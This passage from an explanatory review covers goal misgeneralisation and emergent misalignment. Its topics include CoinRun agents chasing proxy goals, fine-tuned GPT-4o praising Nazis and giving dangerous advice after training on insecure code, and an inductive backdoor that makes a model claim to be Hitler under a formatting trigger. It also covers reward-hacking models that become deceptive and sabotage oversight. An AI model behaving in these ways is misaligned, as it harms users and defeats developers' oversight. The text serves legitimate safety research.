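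|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 | 11 |
| *LangForce* | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| *APT*, backbone insulated from the expert's errors | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| *APT*, backbone and expert trained together | 27 | 28 | 27 |

*LangForce* handles new instructions better than π0.5 but new positions worse. *APT* suggests that *LangForce* makes the policy rely so heavily on words that it neglects the layout. The *APT* policies avoid most of this trade-off, but even the best one fails nearly three-quarters of the time. There is better evidence that the first stage matters from a comparison in another simulation, where the backbone was trained both with and without that stage. Adding it raised success from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects and from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers.

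In *LA4VLA*, Lin and colleagues cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short pieces and paired each with a description of the movement, such as lowering an object towards a target. They trained the network on these pieces without images, giving it only the description and the robot's own state, so it couldn't rely on the scene. The network still needs images later to find objects.

Mixing these pieces with ordinary robot data in pretraining raised success on real tasks to 83.3%, 45 points above the same model without robot pretraining. The gain was 17.8 points on a simulated benchmark called MetaWorld and 3.4 points on LIBERO. Any useful practice at moving would produce part of these gains. But pretraining on descriptions and movements alone helped more than pretraining on ordinary robot data alone, which suggests the descriptions contribute something. High scores on LIBERO don't show whether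 the policy follows instructions better, since other policies do well on most of the benchmark without instructions.

Both methods separate information that ordinary demonstrations always present together. Their success makes it plausible that training order matters as well as the data, but the experiments don't show which order is better, since the two methods used different models and tests.

### Why π0.7 can go against its habits

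Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence report that π0.7 can overcome this kind of bias. In their data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In one test, they asked the robot to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. In another, they asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though they had collected data only for moving it the other way. π0.5 and π0.6 struggled with both tasks, and π0.7 got much further. The company gives no exact figures for these tests.

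The training data are one likely reason. The policies in LIBERO-CF had been fine-tuned on a small benchmark in which most scenes had one task, whereas π0.7 learned from many tasks and homes, and the company tested it without further fine-tuning. Its data also label individual steps, so the same kitchen can appear with both "open the fridge door" and "pick up the plate", and the scene alone doesn't determine what the robot should do. But avoiding narrow fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier general-purpose models also had trouble with the reversed tasks.

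Another difference is that π0.7 can use generated subgoal images, which were critical for moving food to the fridge. An image of the food in the fridge shows the policy the goal, so it can follow the instruction even if it responds weakly to words. The image generator still has to interpret the instruction, but it has learned from web images and isn't limited to the habits in the robot data. The test is therefore good evidence that the whole system can go against its habits, but weaker evidence that the policy itself has learned to give words more weight than the scene.

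Knowledge insulation, which keeps the action expert's errors from changing the backbone, doesn't seem to be enough to make a robot follow new instructions. π0.5, which was trained with it, scored about 1% in the *APT* comparison when the instruction named a new object.

The reversed tasks may also be easier than many of those in LIBERO-CF. Clearing a table the wrong way round uses familiar objects and movements, and only the destinations change. The company also gave robots credit for partial progress. But π0.5 did badly on both the company's tests and LIBERO-CF, so easier tests probably don't account for all of π0.7's improvement.

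Ai and colleagues tested how much varied data helps on other new tasks, but not on these reversals, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed. Testing π0.7 on LIBERO-CF's scenes with and without the generated images, and before and after fine-tuning on LIBERO, would help to separate their effects.

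## Why training examples do not settle which goal is learned

The demonstrations in Yang and colleagues' experiment with cubes and plates were equally consistent with following the instruction and with matching the colours. Any limited set of training examples can be ambiguous in this way, whether the system is a robot, a game-playing agent or a language model. The system can then learn the wrong rule even if every reward in training was correct.

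### Two goals, one score

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe the problem with two reward functions. R is the true goal, which rewards what the designers want, and R̃ is a proxy for it. A level θ is one version of the environment, such as one maze. V^R(π; θ) is the reward that policy π can expect there under R, and V^R̃(π; θ) is the same under the proxy. A level doesn't distinguish the two goals if

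argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ)

Every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. If this holds in every training level, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly never loses any reward, so training does not correct it.

For example, an agent might be trained on a grid with three rows and five columns. It starts at the left end of the middle row and gets 1 point for collecting a coin, which is at the right end of that row in every training level. A policy that heads for the coin and a policy that always moves right make the same four moves in these levels, and differ only when the coin is somewhere else.

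| Position of the coin | "Reach the coin" | "Go right" |
|---|---|---|
| Right end of the middle row (all training levels) | 1 | 1 |
| Centre of the middle row | 1 | 1 |
| Centre of the top row | 1 | 0 |
| Any of the 14 free squares, on average | 1 | 0.29 |

A million more levels with the coin at the right end wouldn't help to separate the policies. In the last row, the policy that ignores the coin still runs into it 29% of the time because four of the 14 squares are on its path, so testers need a comparison.

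### Equal test scores, different models

Models without goals have the same problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the training distribution. One example is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. With invented numbers, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a rate of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of people will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts under 5%.

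D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in neural networks by training the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned a larger model 30 times after it had learned from a much bigger collection of images. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
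|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-back photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Photographs with altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies performed almost identically on the ordinary test, but their performance varied much more on some of the other tests. A copy's score on the ordinary test was also a poor predictor of its performance on corrupted photographs.

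The same thing happened with language models. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT, fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, and got 100 models that matched human ratings about equally well. They measured whether each model rated sentences about a profession as closer to sentences about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, so some models relied on gender much more than others.

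The variation between copies is good evidence that the training data allowed more than one outcome and that the result depended on chance. If the data had forced the models into the mistake, all the copies should have made it to the same degree. The effect is less clear in a test of skin-condition classifiers, where sampling noise could explain most of the variation between skin types.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

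Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralisation. They define this as a failure in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has instead lost its capabilities. The boat in CoastRunners is also a different case, because its score was a poor stand-in for winning the race, whereas the reward in goal misgeneralisation can be exactly right.

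Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right, past various obstacles. After training agents on these levels, they put the coin somewhere else. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

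As in the grid, an agent can collect the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent earned nearly the same reward as before. This is stronger evidence that the agent wasn't looking for the coin.

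Agents missed the coin much less often when Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of training levels, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and their agent could then find it anywhere.

In Langosco and colleagues' agents, two parts trained on the same reward learned different proxies. The critic, which estimates the reward still to come, gave its highest estimates beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to go right rather than to stop at the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there.

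Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model without any reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, a prompt with ten examples of evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. Each example had two unknowns, and the model's replies requested their values before giving the answer. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the expression was 6 + 2, which has none, it output "What's 6?" before answering. The examples were consistent with both asking only for needed values and always asking at least one question first. The prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, so in this case the examples had more influence than a written instruction.

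### What decides between goals that fit

When several goals would earn the same reward in training, which one an agent learns depends partly on chance and partly on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy, a goal that overlaps with the true one in training, when the proxy uses simpler features or provides reward more often. In one of their games, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still tried to collect all the keys, though half of them were useless.

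Agents can learn a proxy even if it doesn't match the true goal perfectly. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always somewhere in the upper right part of a maze. They enlarged this area step by step, and the agents kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

It is harder to predict which features count as simple. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used the same training algorithm in their own mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The two experiments used different shapes, colours and images, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting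 results. Whatever the explanation, it isn't safe to assume that agents prefer colour, even in mazes.

Earlier training also affects which goal a system learns. Brown and Young trained some agents on one object and then on another. The agents continued to favour features of the first object, such as its shape, even when the second object didn't have them. If the two objects shared a feature, its value grew and the agents learned less about the second object's other features.

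Pretraining may therefore influence which goals a language model learns. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. A pretrained language model already has a concept of a coin, so it may learn the goal "reach the coin" much more easily. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) offers some indirect support, citing earlier work in which behaviour learned in further pretraining carried over to new contexts more reliably than behaviour learned in fine-tuning.

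### How far anyone can predict the choice

Brown and Young went furthest in turning these influences into predictions. They give each feature f a salience, s_f, which determines how strongly training on that feature affects the agent's later choices. In the simplest version of their model, an agent trained on a goal object g gives another object x the value

v(x) = v(g) · (sum of s_f² over the features x shares with g) / (sum of s_f² over all features of g)

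Suppose, with invented numbers, that shape has a salience of 2, colour has a salience of 1, and an agent trained on red crosses values them at 5. A blue cross then has a value of 5 × 4/5 = 4 and a red ring has a value of 5 × 1/5 = 1. The chance of choosing the cross over the ring depends on the difference:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(4 − 1)) ≈ 95%

The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 parameters to the behaviour of 298 agents. Even when fitted only to agents trained on one goal, the model predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals better than the alternatives they tried.

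The model's saliences come from the observed choices of similar agents, so it can't yet predict what a new kind of network will learn. All the agents had the same design and operated in small mazes. A version of the model that ignored the order of training did nearly as well as the full model, even though order clearly affected some agents, so the full model probably doesn't capture that effect very well.

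More general theory mostly shows what can go wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that fits two substantially different goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere, but it doesn't give the probability of this happening. For language models, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies when training on data that express some values leads to behaviour that expresses others. The next section covers cases where narrow fine-tuning had harmful effects that few people would have predicted.

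### Is "goal" too strong a word?

Shah and colleagues define goals through behaviour. They require that the system could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra tuning, and that its behaviour there amounts to doing some other task well. The system doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want to achieve it, so the definition avoids much of the dispute over whether the CoinRun agent has a goal or just a habit of pressing right. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also discusses a stronger notion, in which the network represents its goals internally. The CoinRun results don't establish that the agent has goals in this stronger sense.

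The word "goal" is useful if it helps to predict what a system will do. An agent that heads for the end of the level will find its way past new obstacles, while a memorised series of moves would fail. Brown and Young give more support for using the word. For each agent, they fitted a single score to each object. In about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training did not require the agents' choices to be this consistent.

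Saying that Gopher copied the pattern in the examples explains its needless questions just as well as saying that it had a goal of asking them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes a better way to test language models for goals. It has an agent navigate a grid, changes the layout without making the task harder, and checks whether the agent's behaviour stays the same. It also looks for information about the goal in the network's activations. If an agent passed both tests, it would be hard to describe it as merely copying a pattern.

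### Would more varied data solve it?

CoinRun's levels already varied a great deal, but the variety didn't help until it included the coin's position. The problem may therefore be harder to fix than the 2% result makes it look.

A few levels that distinguish the goals may not be enough to settle which one is learned. If 2% of the levels in the grid example have a randomly placed coin, the policy that always goes right still averages 0.986 points in training. A training run that ends within 2% of the best possible score could therefore produce that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this result and tested it in three games. With ordinary training, about 10% of levels had to distinguish the goals for agents to learn the intended one in two of the games, and about 1% in the third.

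They got better results by choosing levels according to regret, the gap between a policy's score on a level and the best possible score. A second algorithm, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. In the grid, the adversary would put the coin in the top row, where going right loses the full point. If training succeeds in keeping the worst regret within a small amount ε, the policy scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

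The strongest version worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it used the exact best possible score for each level. In the game with keys and chests, one version that had to estimate this score did worse than ordinary training.

The method also requires someone who can create the informative situations and reward the agent correctly in them. This is feasible for mazes but much harder for an office assistant. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. More examples from those years wouldn't have taught it when to suggest a video call. Varied data can remove an ambiguity that somebody has thought of or an adversary can find, but nobody has a complete list of what stayed constant in training.

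### Can't we just tell the model the goal?

People can tell a language model what they want, which they couldn't do with the CoinRun agent. If the model trains on many different instructions in the same situation, and the reward depends on following them, a policy that ignores the instructions will lose reward. This is a good reason to expect fewer failures like the CoinRun agent's in broadly trained models.

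An instruction given after narrow training is less reliable. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, naming the right plate rarely helped until extra training examples broke up the colour pairs.

Recent experiments on language-model agents give less direct evidence. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) added a request for good behaviour to the prompt of an agent playing games. The agent committed fewer ethical violations, though still some, and scored about as many points. The experiment used a small Llama 2 model, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

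*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal replaces the overall goal. For example, one agent searched three more times for the same film when it should have moved on to the next step. Such drift may just be a failure to keep track of a long task. Neither study controlled the training so that two goals agreed. The studies therefore show that agents don't always stick to a stated goal, but not that training taught them a different one.

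Training a model to follow instructions can also leave its goal unclear. The goals "do what the person asked" and "produce what the person will approve" lead to the same answer whenever people judge answers correctly. Even a clear request leaves some limits unstated, as a later section discusses.

It can be hard to tell afterwards which goal the training rewarded. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to give informative answers because nearly all its training questions were innocent. But OpenAI had told the people judging its answers to put helpfulness first. If they preferred answers like this one, the model learned what they rewarded, and this isn't a case of goal misgeneralisation.

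## When narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour everywhere

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change how it answers unrelated questions. The change can be useful. For example, models tuned only on poems or recipes also followed other instructions. But in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice after they fine-tuned it to write insecure computer code. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Unlike typical goal misgeneralisation, emergent misalignment starts from bad training examples, but its effects spread surprisingly far beyond them.

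### The insecure-code experiment

According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the training data contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with vulnerable code. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the assistant never mentioned them. Betley and colleagues then asked the model eight open-ended questions, including how to make a quick buck, what it would wish for, and what it thought about women and men.

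Language models judged the answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same questions and describes two GPT-4o judges. One scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values, and the other scores its coherence. Answers that score below 50 for coherence don't count, so a model can't seem malicious just by producing nonsense.

Fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight questions about 20% of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues had picked these questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. The 20% rate rose to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, of the models in the original study, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming,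 showed the strongest effects.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Flawed code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary code | Secure code | None found |
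| Educational | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same flawed code | None found |

The secure dataset shows that fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause this effect. The educational dataset is more informative because its responses are identical to the insecure ones. It didn't make the model malicious, which suggests that learning to write flawed code isn't enough either. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference was apparent intent. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program seems malicious, whereas a teacher's assistant who writes the same code on request doesn't.

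Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational control data and reworded the eight questions to sound like the teaching requests. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never for the original wording. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%, and models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. A legitimate reason in the request therefore greatly reduces the spread of misalignment but doesn't always prevent it.

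### A character that fits the data

A popular explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, and that fine-tuning makes some of them more likely. Bayes' rule shows why the stated reason for the code would matter. Let S be a saboteur and H a helpful assistant. After n training examples, each with a request x and a response y, the odds are

p(S | data) / p(H | data) = p(S) / p(H) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, S) / p(yᵢ | xᵢ, H)

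Suppose, with invented numbers, that the saboteur starts with a probability of 0.1%, and that a saboteur would write unrequested flawed code 90% of the time and a helpful assistant 10% of the time. Each example of such code multiplies the saboteur's odds by 9, so after four examples its probability is 87%. If the user asks for flawed code, both characters are equally likely to write it, so the probability stays at 0.1%. Fine-tuning doesn't perform this calculation, but it does favour whatever makes the training responses more probable.

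Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

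This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed as a result. But nine other features also had strong effects, several of them related to sarcasm, and different training sets activated different mixtures of features.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. The reward was a number and contained no text describing such a persona, so the model must have drawn on something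 it already had.

Later work supports the idea that these characters come from pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models, then searched a million web documents for text that activated them and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions in a model's activations before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that fine-tuning creates them.

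Wang and colleagues also brought the misaligned GPT-4o back to almost normal with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also describes a recovery that seemed almost immediate, but a difference in the length of the training responses explained most of it. This is a reason to check whether response length also explains Wang and colleagues' result.

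### Why the model doesn't just learn to write bad code

The insecure-code data also fits a third character, an assistant that writes flawed code but is otherwise helpful. The training examples are consistent with both this assistant and a saboteur, so something else must lead the model to learn the broader lesson.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that the broad solution is easier to learn. In Dubiński and colleagues' summary of their 2026 finding, broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different directions in the model's activations, and fine-tuning arrives at the broad one by default. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule, but none of their runs behaved clearly better on other questions while fitting the training data equally well.

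Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most had learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in other areas. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion weights, had learned 93% of the task after 8 of 40 steps and did not yet show significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that eventually led to misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

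The broad solution may be easier even if it appears later. A model that already writes flawed code reliably can still lower its loss, and the broad change may be the easiest way to do that. How well early stopping works also depends on the subject. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, general misalignment appeared early, and they could never avoid it without giving up more than 10% of what the model had learned.

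Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a sudden change of character. They predicted which questions would get bad answers using only the model as it was before the harmful fine-tuning. For each question x, they calculated

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), c)

Here h(x) is the list of activations that the question produces in the original model, and c is the average of these lists for the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a small d means the model represents the question much like the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more evil answers to questions with a smaller d. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. These correlations use scores averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, so a single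 answer is probably harder to predict.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of training data but kept the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into a computer function that returned the same advice. Such changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They then compared the directions in which different datasets had moved a model's activations. Bad medical and bad financial advice moved them in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.77, but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it worse.

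This is strong evidence against a single switch that turns any model evil, but weaker evidence against characters being part of the explanation, because a model could imitate a villain more strongly when a question resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which the character depends on cues in the prompt. Wang and colleagues also found that insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of bad behaviour.

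### Odd lessons from harmless data

A model can also generalise oddly from harmless data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, from December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to respond as if it lived in the 19th century. The character explanation fits this well, since the people who used those names in the pretraining text mostly wrote long ago.

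In another of their experiments, which Dubiński and colleagues repeated, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, and 3,000 ordinary examples. Only the Hitler examples included an unusual formatting instruction. The model behaved normally unless a prompt included that instruction. With the instruction, it identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

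A backdoor is a hidden cue that sets off a behaviour. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* calls some of its examples inductive because the model learns the behaviour by generalising instead of memorising it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a similar case, in which fine-tuning on stories about human characters taught an assistant to give harmful advice to rude users. The training data never showed an assistant doing this, and 100 of these stories, or 1.7% of the data, were enough.

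Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found emergent misalignment after training on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after training on popular ones. Malicious intent doesn't easily explain this, because liking such music harms nobody. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nonetheless treats such answers as malign. Alternatively, the answers may just be unlikely from a polite assistant and more likely from a contrary one.

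Commercial training can also go wrong in this way. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that training on business-skills data had made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Ye and colleagues built an automated search that found 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects. For a sample of 64 of these datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86%.

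The search was designed to find such datasets, so the total doesn't indicate how common they are in normal training. Some of the effects may also be small, since a dataset could qualify with as few as three responses showing the behaviour, if the score was clearly above its starting level. But the prediction test gives developers reason not to rely on people reading the data.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of spread when a model learns to exploit a flaw in its reward, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat in realistic training also misbehaved in other ways. Safety training then removed the bad behaviour from ordinary conversation, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent, according to Dubiński and colleagues.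 Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect in a coding experiment, where the cheating model scored zero on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a stated reason for flawed code reduces the spread, developers could add one themselves. Two groups introduced a method based on this idea, called inoculation prompting, in October 2025. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, leave the responses unchanged, and remove the instruction when people use the model.

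Tan and colleagues first tried this on mathematics answers written in capitalised Spanish. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 to use both Spanish and capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English but still often used capitals.

This makes sense because ordinary fine-tuning raises the correct next token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 after an English question and 0.9 once the prompt asks for Spanish. Then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn those.

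When training models on insecure code, Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Schreiber and Goldstein report that this cut misaligned answers from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. A line about a tendency to make subtle errors in code also worked, but a similar line that only said users often ask for code didn't, so the effect depends on what the instruction says. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, so the method had narrowed what they learned without removing it.

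In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method to reduce the narrow behaviour itself. They trained a small model on programs that passed a visible test by cheating, and added a request to the training prompts for code that would work only on that test. With two of the four requests they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, although every training example was a cheat. The method also reduced flattery in mathematics answers, toxic replies to online posts, and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

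Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that, before training, most strongly produces the bad behaviour. In four of their five tests, this strength correlated with the instruction's success, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The correlation failed in the fifth, where the untuned base model didn't follow the instructions. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), inoculation prompts also often failed to produce the bad behaviour, perhaps because safety training made the model refuse. Small changes of wording matter too. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against flattery than the same sentence with "Respond".

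### When a fix only hides the problem

Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculated model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. They trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most copies then rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without that instruction. With it, they did so nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Even the prohibition "Never adopt any unexpected characters" set off the behaviour in some copies, which a developer couldn't easily guess.

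Other remedies have the same weakness. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed 10% ordinary conversations into the insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when a prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text. Training on 10,000 ordinary examples afterwards worked better. It reduced the rate for prompts asking for Python text to 0.41%, though that was still about ten times the rate for prompts that didn't. Wang and colleagues' quick reversal may therefore have left some misbehaviour that their questions didn't bring out.

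These findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's experience. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced the spread of misalignment from reward cheating by 75% to 90%, and the company has begun using it to train Claude. But those models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, whereas most of the models in *Conditional misalignment* imitated answers from elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences using deliberately wrong trivia answers. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers cut misalignment under the original inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment fell from 18.4% to 3.1% with written reasoning added, but it also fell to 6.3% in a version with the reasoning removed.

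### How widespread is it?

In one of the largest replications, Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models separately on insecure and secure code, then had each version complete 240 sentences. One sentence was about what the model would do to someone who had betrayed it. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship" when trained on secure code, but described a threat with a gun when trained on insecure code. A judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much worse the versions trained on insecure code scored in two training runs with different random seeds.

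| Model | Weights | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven open models showed no significant misalignment. GPT-4o did, so the original finding holds up. But only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs. Larger models were generally more susceptible.

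Small models can also become misaligned, though. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that a model with only 14 billion weights, trained on bad advice instead of code, could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 models. Their low rate therefore applies mainly to insecure code. Medical advice is also closer to what the test measured.

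Turner and colleagues' result also answers the objection that the models have broken down, at least for that model, but the objection still matters for others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and found that all of them became less coherent after harmful fine-tuning. It warns that a less capable model can score worse without becoming more malicious. The two newest models, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible overall, but deception increased in every model. Results did not improve steadily from older to newer models, so it is too early to conclude that developers have solved the problem.

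### Does good conduct spread too?

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tried the reverse experiment. They took a 7-billion-weight model trained for helpfulness but not safety, and fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 good responses to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. The model became safer across a broad test. It also improved on a kind of request they had carefully removed from the training data, such as help with weapons.

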